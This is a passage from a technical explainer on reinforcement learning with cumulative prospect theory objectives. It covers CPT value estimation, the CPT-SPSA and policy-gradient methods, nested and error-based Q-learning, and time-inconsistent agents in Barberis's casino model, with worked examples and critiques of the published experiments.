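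The restriction also rules out some ordinary human choices. In one of Lepel and Barakat's experiments, an agent chose between a sure gain of 2 and an even chance of 5 or nothing, and then between the same amounts as losses. The CPT agent learned to take the sure gain but gamble when facing losses, which is the reflection effect. A distortion risk measure prefers the sure gain only if 5 × w⁺(0.5) is below 2, so w⁺(0.5) must be below 0.4. It prefers to gamble when facing losses only if w⁻(0.5) is also below 0.4. But the formula above requires the two weights to add up to 1, so no distortion risk measure can produce both choices.

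An agent that copies the shape of the CPT weighting function will overweight very good and very bad outcomes, but it still has no level below which a result counts as a loss. *Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization* (2025) compares a CPT-style distortion with other risk measures and notes that it emphasises both extremes, while the others emphasise only one.

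## How is an agent trained on the prospect-theory value of its total reward?

Since backward planning can't optimise a CPT value, researchers adjust the policy directly. The policy is a formula or neural network whose parameters, which are adjustable numbers, set how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation. The training algorithm runs the policy many times, uses the returns to calculate a small change to the parameters, makes that change and repeats. This is routine for an agent that maximises its mean return, but for a CPT agent even measuring how good the current policy is takes some care.

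### Estimating a CPT value from sampled returns

To estimate a mean, one averages a batch of returns and gives each the same weight. In a CPT value, the weight of a return depends on its rank. Prashanth and colleagues therefore sort the n sampled returns from worst to best, X[1] to X[n], and treat each as having a probability of 1/n. The estimate is the total for gains minus the total for losses:

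gains = sum over i of u⁺(X[i]) × [w⁺((n + 1 − i)/n) − w⁺((n − i)/n)]

losses = sum over i of u⁻(X[i]) × [w⁻(i/n) − w⁻((i − 1)/n)]

For a gain of rank i, (n + 1 − i)/n is the share of the batch that did at least as well, and (n − i)/n is the share ranked above it. This is the 1992 weighting rule with observed frequencies in place of known probabilities.

Suppose five runs return −40, −10, 10, 30 and 100, with the reference point at 0 and the standard parameters:

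| Return | Gain-loss utility | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −57.8 | 0.257 | −14.9 |
| −10 | −17.1 | 0.135 | −2.3 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 0.104 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 19.9 | 0.109 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 57.5 | 0.261 | 15.0 |

The contributions add up to 0.8, so a CPT agent would rate this policy barely above a sure 0, even though its mean return is 18. The rating is low mostly because of the one return of −40.

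The formula in the 2015 preprint is a poor choice for implementation because its sum stops one term early and leaves out the best return in the batch. On these five returns it gives about −11. *Stochastic optimization in a cumulative prospect theory framework*, the later journal version by Jie, Prashanth and colleagues, gives the corrected formula used here. The two formulas agree in the limit of very large batches.

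Even the corrected estimate is biased when the batch is small. The earlier gamble, with a 5% chance of winning 100, has a CPT value of 7.6. About 60% of ten-run batches contain no win and give an estimate of 0, while a batch with one win gives 10.7. Over many such batches, the estimates average only 4.7. Averaging many small batches works for an ordinary sample mean, which is unbiased, but only larger batches reduce the bias in a CPT estimate.

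### How many runs an estimate needs

With n runs, the observed frequency of exceeding any given level is typically off by roughly 1/√n. The resulting error in the weights depends on how steep the weighting function is. If its slope is bounded (the function is Lipschitz), the errors in the weights are at most proportional to the errors in the frequencies, and an estimate accurate to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² runs, as for an ordinary average.

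The curves fitted to people have no such limit. Near zero, the standard weighting function for gains behaves like p^0.61, and its slope grows without bound as p shrinks. It does satisfy a weaker condition, Hölder continuity:

|w(p) − w(q)| ≤ H × |p − q|^α

for some constant H and an exponent α of at most 1, here 0.61. A frequency error of 1/√n can then become a weight error of order n^(−α/2), and the number of runs needed rises to the order of 1/ε^(2/α). With α = 0.61, that exponent is about 3.3. Halving the error takes nearly ten times as many runs, where a Lipschitz function would need four times as many.

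Jie and colleagues prove that no estimator can guarantee a better rate across all weighting functions with a given exponent, but many tasks are easier than this worst case. They also show that the rate goes back to 1/ε² if the return can take only a finite number of values, with a constant that depends on the curve's steepness at the cumulative probabilities that occur. The standard curve is infinitely steep only at 0 and 1.

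### CPT-SPSA

Once a program can estimate the CPT value of any policy, it can search for a better one by trial and error. Prashanth and colleagues do this with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a general optimisation method that James Spall published in 1992. SPSA avoids changing one parameter at a time to see whether the estimate rises, which would take at least a thousand estimates per update for a policy with a thousand parameters.

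CPT-SPSA, as they call their version, flips a fair coin for each parameter to get a sign Δᵢ of +1 or −1. It moves every parameter by a small distance δ in the direction of its sign, runs a batch with the shifted policy and estimates the CPT value, C₊. It then does the same with every parameter moved the opposite way, which gives C₋. The estimated slope for parameter i is

(C₊ − C₋) / (2 × δ × Δᵢ)

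If C₊ is 3.0, C₋ is 2.6 and δ is 0.1, every parameter with a plus sign gets a slope of 2 and every parameter with a minus sign gets −2. The program moves each parameter a short step along its slope and, if the step takes it outside its permitted range, moves it back inside. Each slope is a very crude estimate, because the difference between C₊ and C₋ reflects all the parameters at once. But the signs are independent, so the influence of the other parameters averages out over many updates.

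The bias in the CPT estimates doesn't average out, and dividing by δ magnifies it. Since δ has to shrink towards zero for the slopes to become accurate, the batch size m has to grow fast enough that 1/(m^(α/2) × δ) also goes to zero. In the traffic experiment described below, δ shrank like k^(−0.101), where k is the number of updates so far. With α = 0.61, it is enough for the batches to grow like the cube root of k. (Both versions of the paper suggest a schedule for δ and m, but they print the condition on it with the inequality reversed.)

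Under these conditions, the parameters converge to points where no small change would improve the CPT value, or they stop at the edge of the permitted range. Such a point may be only a local optimum. Jie and colleagues also describe a search that draws complete sets of parameters at random, keeps the best ones and concentrates later draws around them. They prove that this search converges to the global optimum, if one exists, as the number of samples goes to infinity, but they don't show how fast.

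### The traffic-light experiment

Jie and colleagues tested CPT-SPSA on a simulated junction with one set of traffic lights and 12 paths through it. The controller received the length of each queue and how long each lane had been on red, and it chose which lights to turn green. The reference point for each path was the delay under lights with fixed timings, so a shorter delay counted as a gain and a longer one as a loss. The objective was the traffic-weighted average of the paths' CPT values, calculated with the standard parameters. Each sample was one driver's delay, so the experiment optimised the CPT value of a driver's delay rather than of the controller's total reward.

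For comparison, they used SPSA to train a second controller that simply minimised the average delay. Training lasted 500 updates. Each update used two simulations of 5,000 steps, with roughly 4,000 delays apiece, so the batches did not grow as the convergence proof requires. The results are averages over ten independent simulations:

| Controller | Average delay | CPT value |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises average delay | 111.67 | 53.31 |
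| Maximises CPT value | 116.21 | 59.91 |

The CPT controller made drivers wait about 4% longer on average, but its CPT value was 12% higher because it avoided very long delays. On one path, delays in the published histogram reach about 525 under the average-delay controller and about 155 under the CPT controller.

These results don't separate the effect of the gain-loss curve from that of probability weighting. The 2015 version of the experiment included a controller with the curve but no weighting. Slides from Prashanth and colleagues' 2016 conference talk show the CPT values from 100 test simulations of each controller. The most common values were around −236 for the average-delay controller, −101 with the curve alone and +27 with both the curve and weighting. That ordering suggests that both components help, but the first two controllers had probably not learned the task properly. In nearly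 every simulation they did worse than the fixed lights, which scored −46. Training in that version was also much shorter, with 200 updates of two 500-step simulations. In the later experiment, the average-delay controller scored +53.

Nobody asked drivers which controller they preferred. The claim that CPT-trained lights would satisfy drivers better depends on parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from students choosing between sums of money. The 2016 slides list, as future work, a crowdsourcing experiment to validate the approach.

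### A policy gradient for CPT values

CPT-SPSA ignores something the program knows exactly, namely how each parameter affects the probability of each action. Policy gradient methods use this information. In REINFORCE, the simplest of them, the program takes each run and calculates the direction G in which to move the parameters to make that run's actions more likely. It then multiplies G by the run's return R and averages over runs:

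slope of the mean return = E[R × G]

Runs with high returns pull the policy towards their actions more strongly than runs with low ones.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018), a survey, held that this approach was unavailable for CPT because the CPT value has no Bellman equation. Lepel and Barakat have since shown that it needs none. The CPT value depends on the probabilities that the felt gain or loss exceeds each level z, and each of these probabilities is itself a mean, the average of a quantity that is 1 when the run exceeds the level and 0 otherwise. The REINFORCE formula therefore gives its slope:

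slope of P(u⁺(R) > z) = E[G, counted only for runs with u⁺(R) > z]

By the chain rule, the slope of the weighted probability is this slope multiplied by w⁺′, the derivative of the weighting function at that probability. Adding up over all levels z, a run with a gain counts at every level below its own felt gain. The same argument applies to losses, and the result is

slope of the CPT value = E[φ(R) × G]

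φ(R) = ∫ w⁺′(P(u⁺(R′) > z)) dz − ∫ w⁻′(P(u⁻(R′) > z)) dz

where the first integral runs from 0 to u⁺(R), the second from 0 to u⁻(R), and R′ is the return of another run of the same policy. The only change from REINFORCE is that φ(R) replaces R. It measures how much the CPT value would change if a return of that size became slightly more likely. If the probabilities are undistorted, both derivatives equal 1 and φ(R) is just the gain-loss utility of R. If the utility is also a straight line with no loss aversion and the reference point is zero, φ(R) is R itself.

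In the example with five returns, REINFORCE multiplies the directions by −40, −10, 10, 30 and 100, so the best run has by far the most influence on the update. With the standard parameters, φ gives −41.7, −10.7, 4.2, 10.5 and 34.2, so the worst run has the most influence.

### The algorithm

The program can't calculate φ exactly, because it doesn't know the true distribution of returns. Lepel and Barakat estimate it from sorted samples. They start with some initial parameters, a gain-loss curve, two weighting functions and a list of step sizes, and then repeat the following steps:

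1. Run the current policy m times and record the states, actions and rewards. These are the runs the agent learns from.
2. Run the same policy another n times, for comparison only. Convert each return into a felt gain and a felt loss (one of which is zero) and sort the two lists.
3. For each learning run with a gain, go up the sorted list of felt gains as far as the run's own value. Multiply each gap between neighbouring values by the slope of w⁺ at the share of comparison runs that lie above the gap, and add up the results. Treat losses in the same way with w⁻ and subtract their total. This gives the estimate of φ.
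4. Multiply each learning run's direction G by its estimated φ, and average over the m runs.
5. Move the parameters along this average by the current step size.

Apart from the extra runs and the sorting, this is ordinary REINFORCE. Lepel and Barakat's code uses a single batch for both purposes, which avoids the extra runs. The theorem allows the policy to depend on the whole history, so the designer can include in the policy's input the accumulated reward that an optimal CPT policy may need. In most of their experiments, however, the network's input was only the current state, and when they included history, they added a few past states.

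### Guarantees and smoothing

If the batches keep growing and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the parameters converge to the set of stationary points, where the slope of the CPT value is zero. Unlike CPT-SPSA, the method doesn't divide its estimation error by a shrinking δ, so the proof doesn't require the batches to grow at a particular rate. With a fixed step size, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ runs (about 1/ε² updates with about 1/ε² runs each) to reach a point where the slope is at most ε, so halving ε takes about 16 times as many runs. The number of runs needed to estimate the slope to a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

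A stationary point may not be a good policy. In one of Lepel and Barakat's tests, a simulated car crossed a small city grid whose central roads were prone to congestion. The route that suited a risk-neutral agent was also a local optimum for a strongly risk-averse one, and training sometimes got stuck on that route. Lepel and Barakat added a temporary bonus for acting randomly and, on a 4 × 4 grid, began with a few steps of risk-neutral training.

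The guarantees also exclude the standard weighting functions in their original form. The algorithm uses the slope of the weighting function, which is infinite at 0 and 1. If a learning run beats every comparison run, the share of comparison runs above its last gap is zero, and the estimate of φ is infinite. Lepel and Barakat's remedy is to cut off a small piece of width s at each end of the curve and stretch the rest to fit:

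new w(p) = [w(s + (1 − 2s) × p) − w(s)] / [w(1 − s) − w(s)]

The slope is now bounded everywhere, but the agent's preferences have changed somewhat. With s = 0.01, the weight on a 1% chance of the best gain falls from 0.055 to 0.030, and the weight on a 5% chance falls from 0.132 to 0.103. This removes more than half of the overweighting of the 1% chance, which matters if the designer chose CPT for its treatment of rare events. A smaller s changes the preferences less but leaves the curve steeper near the ends, so accurate estimates take more runs. CPT-SPSA doesn't use the slope of the weighting function, and its estimation results cover the original curve, although at the slower rate.

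### The bandit and grid tests

Lepel and Barakat's choice between a sure 2 and an even chance of 5 or nothing, mentioned earlier, is a bandit problem, a task in which the agent faces the same choice repeatedly and the state never changes. They trained the CPT agent, a standard policy gradient agent and an agent with an exponential, risk-averse utility on the gain and loss versions, and repeated the experiment five times. The standard agent chose the option with the higher mean in each version, which was the gamble for gains and the sure option for losses. The exponential agent chose the sure option in both versions. Only the CPT agent showed the reflection effect, taking the sure gain but gambling over losses.

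Lepel and Barakat conclude that expected utility can't reproduce both choices, which is true of a utility function that is concave throughout, like the exponential one they tested. But the CPT agent's gain-loss curve, with its exponent of 0.6, produces both choices without any probability weighting. The sure 2 has a utility of 1.52 and the gamble 0.5 × 2.63, or 1.31, so the agent prefers the sure gain and, with the signs reversed, the gamble. The experiment therefore supports the S-shaped curve around a reference point but gives no evidence that weighting matters. The result also depends on the exponent. With the standard parameters, the agent would take the sure gain but also, by a narrow margin, the sure loss (before multiplying by λ, the sure loss has a felt size of 1.84 and the gamble 1.87).

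A second test compared the policy gradient with CPT-SPSA on square grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9 cells. The agent started in a corner and received a small penalty for every move. Each episode ended when the agent reached a diagonal of cells that had the same expected reward but different amounts of risk, with the safest in the centre. The policy was a table of action probabilities for each cell, and Lepel and Barakat tuned the step sizes of both methods. Over ten runs per grid size, CPT-SPSA performed worse as the grid grew, while the policy gradient continued to perform well.

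One would expect this from how the two methods work. In CPT-SPSA, each table entry's estimated slope contains noise from all the others, and a table with four actions per cell grows from 36 entries on the smallest grid to 324 on the largest. The test supports the claim that the policy gradient scales better than CPT-SPSA, but the largest grid has only 81 cells, so the test provides little evidence of how either method would perform with a large neural network.

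### The trading and electricity tests

Lepel and Barakat also trained an agent on a more realistic task, trading Bitcoin at prices from May 2018 to March 2022. At each step the agent could bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out of the market, and its reward was the logarithm of the change in its portfolio's value, after fees and interest. They trained it for 100 episodes of 25 steps with different reference points and exponents. Lowering either the reference point or the exponent raised the CPT value of the agent's returns.

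Neither finding shows that the agents traded differently. Lowering the reference point raises the CPT value of any policy, even one that never changes, because more of its returns count as gains. Lowering the exponent also raises the value of small gains. For example, 0.1^0.88 is 0.13, while 0.1^0.5 is 0.32. To show a change in behaviour, one would have to compare the agents' positions or their profits and losses in money, which the published curves don't do.

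Lepel and Barakat's electricity test does make such a comparison. A simulated home with solar panels and a battery decided how much power to buy or sell over 24 hours, at prices taken from a national network. They trained policies with three weighting functions (neutral, risk-averse and risk-seeking) and ran each trained policy 10,000 times. The risk-averse policy kept more power in the battery until late in the day and had the mildest bad outcomes. The risk-seeking policy sold heavily when prices were high, at the risk of having to buy power back later, and had the best good outcomes. The neutral policy had the highest mean. The weighting clearly changed what the agent did, but their risk-averse and risk-seeking functions each consist of two straight segments and overweight either the worst or the best outcomes. The human-fitted curve overweights both, and they did not report how a home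 controller trained on it would behave.

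## How can prospect theory be applied inside step-by-step value learning?

CPT-SPSA and the policy gradient both need the total reward of a finished run before they can update the policy. Many reinforcement learning algorithms update after every step instead. In Q-learning, a standard example, the agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the return it will collect after taking a in s. After a step that pays r and leads to state s′, it calculates

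prediction error = r + d × (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)

and adds a small fraction η of this error to Q(s, a). The discount factor d, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Step-by-step value learning works because an average return can be built up one step at a time, which isn't true of the value that cumulative prospect theory (CPT) assigns to a total reward. Some researchers therefore apply CPT's distortion within each step. This restores a recursive equation, but the agent then maximises something other than the CPT value of its total reward.

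### Nesting the CPT value

Lin and Marcus (2013), in *Dynamic programming with non-convex risk-sensitive measures*, took this approach, and Lin (2013), in *Stochastic Systems with Cumulative Prospect Theory*, a doctoral thesis, sets it out in detail. For a task of three steps, the objective is

C(r(0) + C(r(1) + C(r(2))))

in place of C(r(0) + r(1) + r(2)). Each inner C is calculated from the state the agent has reached by then. The value of a state is therefore the best available C(r + V(s′)), where V(s′) is the value of the next state. Backward planning is exact because the objective is itself a backward calculation, which also means that the agent has no reason to abandon its plan later.

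*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* describes nesting as optimising the sum of each period's CPT value. This description is only roughly right, because C(r + V) generally differs from C(r) + V.

Lin's proof requires that higher rewards never lower a gamble's value and that doubling every reward doubles that value. The second condition excludes prospect theory's standard exponent of 0.88, and Lin's worked version uses straight lines for gains and losses. That version mainly keeps the probability weighting from prospect theory.

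In one example from the thesis, people choose between a job and starting a business. For a poor person with one decision left, the job leads to a total of 3 for certain. The business leads to 1, or to 100 with a chance of 0.1%, so its mean is only 1.1. Lin's weighting function turns 0.1% into 5.8%, which raises the value of the business to 6.7. The best policy is to start the business 85% of the time, which has a value of 7.1, so nesting doesn't remove the advantage of randomising. At the earlier of the two decisions, the figure is 92%. Lin compares the fall from 92% to 85% with people's tendency to become more cautious as they age. The payoffs and probabilities are only illustrative.

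### Learning nested values from experience

Lin's method requires the probabilities to be known. Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, adapted it to an agent that has to learn by trial and error. Their agent minimises costs, and its update is

new Q(s, a) = (1 − η) × Q(s, a) + η × C(cost + d × average Q in s′)

where the average covers the actions that the current policy might take in s′. To estimate C, the program tries action a many times from the same state, sorts the results and weights them by rank, as Jie and colleagues do with whole returns. A single try would not be enough. One result on its own gets a weight of w(1), which is 1 however unlikely the result was, so averaging over many single tries would keep the gain-loss curve but lose the probability weighting. In practice the agent needs a simulator that can return it to the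 same state again and again.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested two versions, CPT-SARSA and CPT-Actor-Critic, the second of which learns its policy separately from its Q-values. The agent had to cross a grid from one corner to the other, and each move had a 10% chance of going astray. Ordinary cells cost 1. In a small grid with one obstacle that cost 5, both CPT agents avoided the obstacle in nearly all of 100 runs, sometimes at a higher total cost. A larger grid had four obstacles that cost 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the average number of visits per run was as follows:

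| Cost of the obstacle | CPT-SARSA | CPT-Actor-Critic | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.87 | 29.82 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 1.42 | 4.55 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These differences are too large for risk attitude to explain. An agent that had learned to minimise its expected cost would not enter a cost-10 cell thirty times when CPT-SARSA almost never needed to. In most runs on this grid, the CPT agents also had a lower total cost. More likely, the Q-learning agent had not finished learning.

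The test also leaves out loss aversion. Every outcome was a cost, so all fell on the same side of the reference point, and the curves had no loss-aversion parameter λ. Ramasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the CPT agents behave more like a human user, but they didn't compare the agents with people.

### When the curve is too steep

Proofs that Q-learning converges usually rely on a contraction argument. If two tables of estimates differ by at most 1, they differ by at most d after one round of average updates, at most d² after two, and so on, where d is the discount factor. Because d is less than 1, the difference shrinks toward zero, so every starting table leads to the same final one.

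This argument can fail when the gain-loss curve is steep. With a λ of 2.25 and a discount factor of 0.9, a difference of 1 between two estimates of a future loss grows to about 2 in one round. Loss aversion also compounds, because the agent applies λ again at every earlier step. With the same settings and a curve that is straight on each side of zero, a sure loss of 1 two steps ahead has a nested value of about −9 now.

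Ramasubramanian and colleagues claim that their update is a contraction, but their stated conditions don't limit the slope of the utility curve. The line u(x) = 3x satisfies those conditions, yet with a discount factor of 0.9 it can make differences between value estimates grow by a factor of 2.7 per round. The problem did not arise in their experiments because they used the curve x^0.88, which has a slope below 1 for any cost of at least 1.

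Borkar and Chandak (2021), in *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*, study what happens without a contraction. Their update, which Chandak (2020), in *Prospect Theoretic Q-Learning*, a set of slides, writes out, is

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + η × [r + d × u(Q(s′, a′)) − Q(s, a)]

where a′ is usually the action that looks best in s′ and occasionally a random one. (The full version also adds a little noise to the estimate inside u.) The S-shaped function u exaggerates estimates above a reference point and shrinks those below it. It distorts only the estimated future, not the reward just received, and there is no probability weighting.

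If the slope of u stays below 1/d everywhere, there is one stable set of values, as usual. If it exceeds 1/d in the middle of the curve, there may be several. Suppose a task has one state and one action and pays 1 at every step, with d = 0.9. Ordinary Q-learning settles at 10 from any starting estimate. Now let u(x) = 10/(1 + e^(5 − x)), which is centred on 5 and has a slope of 2.5 there. Leaving out the noise, the estimate can only settle where

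Q = 1 + 0.9 × u(Q)

This equation has solutions near 1.2, 4.6 and 9.9. The middle one is unstable, so an agent that starts with an estimate of 4 drifts down to 1.2, while one that starts at 5 climbs to 9.9, although both receive the same rewards. An agent whose table starts at zero, as is common, would learn the pessimistic value of 1.2.

Borkar and Chandak prove that the estimates still settle from typical starting points. They model the estimates' average motion with a differential equation in which raising one estimate never pushes another down. Such systems have a highest and a lowest equilibrium, with any others between them. According to Chandak's slides, at most one equilibrium has all its values in the flat upper part of the curve, and at most one has them all in the flat lower part. Any such equilibrium is stable, while an equilibrium with all its values in the steep part is unstable.

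In simulations with up to 100 states and a steep curve, learning usually ended at one of two equilibria, depending on where it began. Chandak also built a four-state system with four stable equilibria, but learning reached the extra ones only from starting points close to them. A designer who uses this rule should train from both high and low initial values, because the result of a single run may depend more on where it started than on the task.

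Another option is to leave learning undistorted and apply prospect theory only when the agent chooses an action. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) does this in repeated games, using ordinary Q-learning to estimate the payoffs.

### Bending the prediction error

In 2002 Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier proposed multiplying positive prediction errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, where κ is between −1 and 1. When κ is above zero, negative errors change the value estimate more than positive errors of the same size, which makes the agent risk averse.

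Take a fair bet on +1 or −1, and let negative errors count twice as much as positive ones (κ = 1/3). If v is the learned value, it stops drifting when the two pulls balance:

0.5 × (1 − v) = 0.5 × 2 × (1 + v)

This gives v = −1/3. At that value, a win produces a surprise of 4/3 and a loss produces a surprise of −2/3, which is doubled to −4/3. The agent values the bet as if it won one time in three. The same rule treats a 5% chance of the better outcome as 2.6% and a 95% chance as 90%. It underweights the better outcome at all odds, whereas prospect theory's weighting function overweights small chances of winning.

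The reference point here is the agent's own expectation, which changes as it learns. If the bet pays 101 or 99 instead, the learned value is 99.67, still about 0.33 below the mean. A loss-averse CPT agent with a reference point of zero would treat both payoffs as gains, so with a value function that is linear over gains and no probability weighting, it would value the bet at 100. The error-based agent also learns to value sure amounts at face value, so its loss aversion doesn't compound over steps that involve no uncertainty.

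*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) calls the 2002 rule a heuristic because its learned values do not correspond to the free energy. The free energy is a certainty equivalent that, for normally distributed outcomes, depends on the mean and the variance. The paper's alternative rule changes the step size smoothly instead of switching abruptly between two sizes.

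Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the rule by passing the error through any suitable utility function:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + η × u(prediction error)

For a single gamble X, the learned value is the number m at which the average of u(X − m) is zero. Shen and colleagues prove that learning converges to a single answer if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the step sizes shrink suitably, and the slope of u stays between two positive limits. A steep curve does no harm here because the old estimate is also inside u, so a steeper curve corrects it faster. Power curves break the slope condition at zero, so they replace a small piece of the curve there with a straight line.

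They say that an S-shaped u reproduces key effects of prospect theory without a separate weighting function. For probability weighting this is doubtful. If u has the same exponent l for positive and negative errors and no loss aversion, a gamble with two outcomes gives

perceived odds = (true odds)^(1/l)

With l = 0.88, the agent treats a 5% chance as 3.4%, so it underweights rare outcomes. It would overweight them only with an exponent above 1, which reverses the S-shape of u. Shen and colleagues match the underweighting to prospect theory's curve for losses, but the function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to losses also overweights small probabilities. An agent with an S-shaped u behaves more like the people who learned the odds by pressing buttons, although much of those people's behaviour is explained by small samples.

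### Evidence from choices and brain scans

In 2012, Yael Niv and three colleagues tested whether people learn at different rates from positive and negative prediction errors. According to the review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, participants learned the values of stimuli with equal average payoffs but different variances. The researchers compared ordinary learning, learning with a curved utility for rewards, and learning with separate rates for positive and negative errors. The model with separate rates fitted the choices best. Participants who avoided risk had higher rates for negative errors, and risk seekers had higher rates for positive ones. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region that responds to reward, followed the prediction errors closely enough for the researchers to recover the learned values from it.

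The link between learning rates and risk aversion is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model can represent risk preferences only through different learning rates. Its better fit than a curved-utility model is more informative, because the curved-utility model could also have explained the risk aversion.

Shen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a longer task. Thirty people played 80 rounds of a stock market game. Each round had three linked decisions, and in each decision they invested between 0 and 3 euros. Investing heavily throughout had the highest expected return. Seventeen people mostly did so, six mostly followed the most cautious path, which lost money on average, and seven showed no clear pattern. The researchers scored each model by its fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. Applying a curve to the rewards improved the score by 23 points over ordinary Q-learning,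 and applying the same kind of curve to the prediction errors instead improved it by 500. For most participants, the fitted curve was S-shaped.

Risk preferences may not fully explain this large difference. Applying a curve to the errors also changes how quickly someone learns from large and small surprises, so the model could fit better only because it describes learning speed better.

The brain scans are ambiguous in a similar way. The model's prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. But they also correlated strongly with the rewards (above 0.7 for every participant), so the striatum could have been responding to reward alone. The Q-values differ more clearly between models, since those from the error-based model correlated with activity in several regions, while those from ordinary Q-learning correlated with activity in none.

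### Two coin flips under each rule

Suppose an agent can play either two fair coin flips or none, and each flip wins 180 or loses 100. Losses count double, but gains and losses are otherwise valued linearly. The reference point is zero, and there is no probability weighting or discounting. For the error-based agent, negative errors count double.

| What the agent learns | Value of one flip | Value of both flips | Choice |
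|---|---|---|---|
| CPT value of the total | −10 | +30 | play |
| Nested CPT value | −10 | −25 | refuse |
| Error-based value | −6.7 | −13.3 | refuse |

An agent that evaluates the total offsets a loss on one flip with a win on the other and finishes 80 ahead. It ends up behind only if it loses both flips, which happens a quarter of the time. The nested agent first values the second flip at −10, then adds that to each result of the first flip and gets 0.5 × 170 − 0.5 × 2 × 110, or −25. It doubles the possible loss on each flip before the other flip can offset it. The error-based agent just adds up the values of two unattractive bets.

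Refusing the game is consistent with both stepwise objectives. *Reference Points and Learning* (Beggs, 2021) shows that certain learning rules with adjustable reference points lead to recursive preferences, in which the value of a plan depends on the next outcome and the value of what follows. But a designer who wants to maximize the CPT value of the total has to use whole returns, since neither stepwise agent would play this game.

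The better approach for predicting people depends on when they evaluate their gains and losses. Someone who feels each loss as it happens may well refuse the flips, as the stepwise agents do, while someone who looks only at the final balance should accept them. The error-based rule is the easiest to run because it learns from each step without a simulator or repeated tries, but it has no fixed reference point and no separate control over probability weighting.

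## Why does an agent with distorted probabilities abandon its own plan?

A nested agent has no reason to change its plan halfway through a task, but an agent that maximises the CPT value of its total reward can abandon its plan even when the task involves only one decision.

### One decision, ranked twice

Suppose a task begins with a stage that the agent can't influence. There is a 90% chance that the task ends there with no reward. Otherwise, the agent reaches a second stage, where it chooses between a certain reward of 240 and a 10% chance of 1,000. Assume that the reference point is zero, utility is linear, and the probability-weighting parameter γ is 0.61, the standard value for gains.

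| When the agent evaluates | Cash in | Hold out | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 10% chance of 240, worth 45 | 1% chance of 1,000, worth 55 | hold out |
| On reaching the second stage | sure 240, worth 240 | 10% chance of 1,000, worth 186 | cash in |

The agent has learned nothing relevant to the choice. It knew from the start that it would face the choice only if the first stage went well, and neither the prizes nor the odds have changed. An agent that maximises its expected return would cash in whether it decided before the first stage or on reaching the choice, since cashing in has the higher average both times (24 against 10 before the first stage, 240 against 100 at the choice).

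On arrival, the agent divides every probability by its chance of getting there, so 1% becomes 10% and 10% becomes certainty. This step, conditioning, leaves the ratio between the two probabilities at one to ten. But the agent compares decision weights, and their ratio does change:

w(0.01) / w(0.1) = 0.30, but w(0.1) / w(1) = 0.19

Beforehand, holding out gets 30% of the weight that cashing in gets, so the agent prefers to hold out if the sure amount is below about 297. On arrival, holding out gets only 19% of that weight, and the agent prefers it only if the sure amount is below 186. For any amount between the two, the agent plans to hold out but cashes in when it arrives. This happens because weighting and conditioning don't commute, meaning that their order affects the result. Only power functions, w(p) = p^a, keep the ratio of weights the same beforehand and on arrival, and a power function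 can't overweight small chances while underweighting large ones.

Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the plan an agent judges best now is no longer the one it judges best when the later steps arrive. If the value function has the standard exponent of 0.88 instead of being linear, the agent still reverses its choice, though its initial preference for holding out becomes very slight (24.1 against 23.2).

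### Barberis's casino

In 2012 the economist Nicholas Barberis built a model of casino gambling around this effect. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* describes his model, in which a gambler can take up to five fair bets, each winning or losing $1, and can leave after any of them. The gambler's reference point is the money he arrived with. In the main example, λ is 1.5, the exponent is 0.95 and γ is 0.5, so loss aversion is weaker and probability weighting stronger than in the standard parameters. To find the best plan, Barberis had a computer try all 32,768 plans that depend only on the number of bets so far and the current winnings.

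A single bet is unattractive to this gambler, with a CPT value of −0.18, but the best plan for five bets is worth +0.34. The plan is to leave as soon as he is behind or has fallen back to even, and otherwise play to the end. This turns a series of symmetric bets into something like a lottery ticket, with a 50% chance of losing $1 and a 3.1% chance of winning $5. The weighting function gives that 3.1% chance a weight of 13.1%.

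Suppose he loses the first bet. He planned to leave at this point, but leaving means a sure $1 loss, which has a value of −1.5. One more bet would leave him either even or $2 down, which has a value of −1.02, so he stays. At the entrance, the same extra bet was a bad idea because it replaced a 50% chance of losing $1, which contributes −0.53, with a 25% chance of losing $2, which contributes −0.78. After the first loss, the chance of ending $2 down has risen from 25% to 50%, and the weighting function no longer exaggerates it.

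When he is winning, the reversal goes the other way. He plans to take the last bet if he is $2 ahead, for the sake of the rare big win. Once he is there, the last bet is a coin flip between $1 and $3, which is worth 1.65 to him, while a sure $2 is worth 1.93, so he leaves. Barberis tried more than 8,000 combinations of parameters and found that gamblers who didn't foresee their reversals typically planned to stop when losing but ended up stopping when winning. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* cites laboratory and field evidence that people deviate from their plans in this direction.

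### Precommitted, naive and sophisticated agents

What the gambler ends up doing depends on whether he foresees the reversal and whether he can bind himself. Economists distinguish three types, following Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s:

- A precommitted agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out regardless of what it would prefer later.
- A naive agent chooses the best plan at every step, takes that plan's first action, and then plans again, without allowing for the fact that it will do so.
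- A sophisticated agent knows that it will re-evaluate and can't prevent it. It therefore treats its later choices as given and picks the best action now in light of them.

In Barberis's example, without coin flips to guide decisions, the three types finish as follows:

| Final result | Precommitted | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$5 | 3.1% | 0 | 0 |
| +$3 | 9.4% | 12.5% | 0 |
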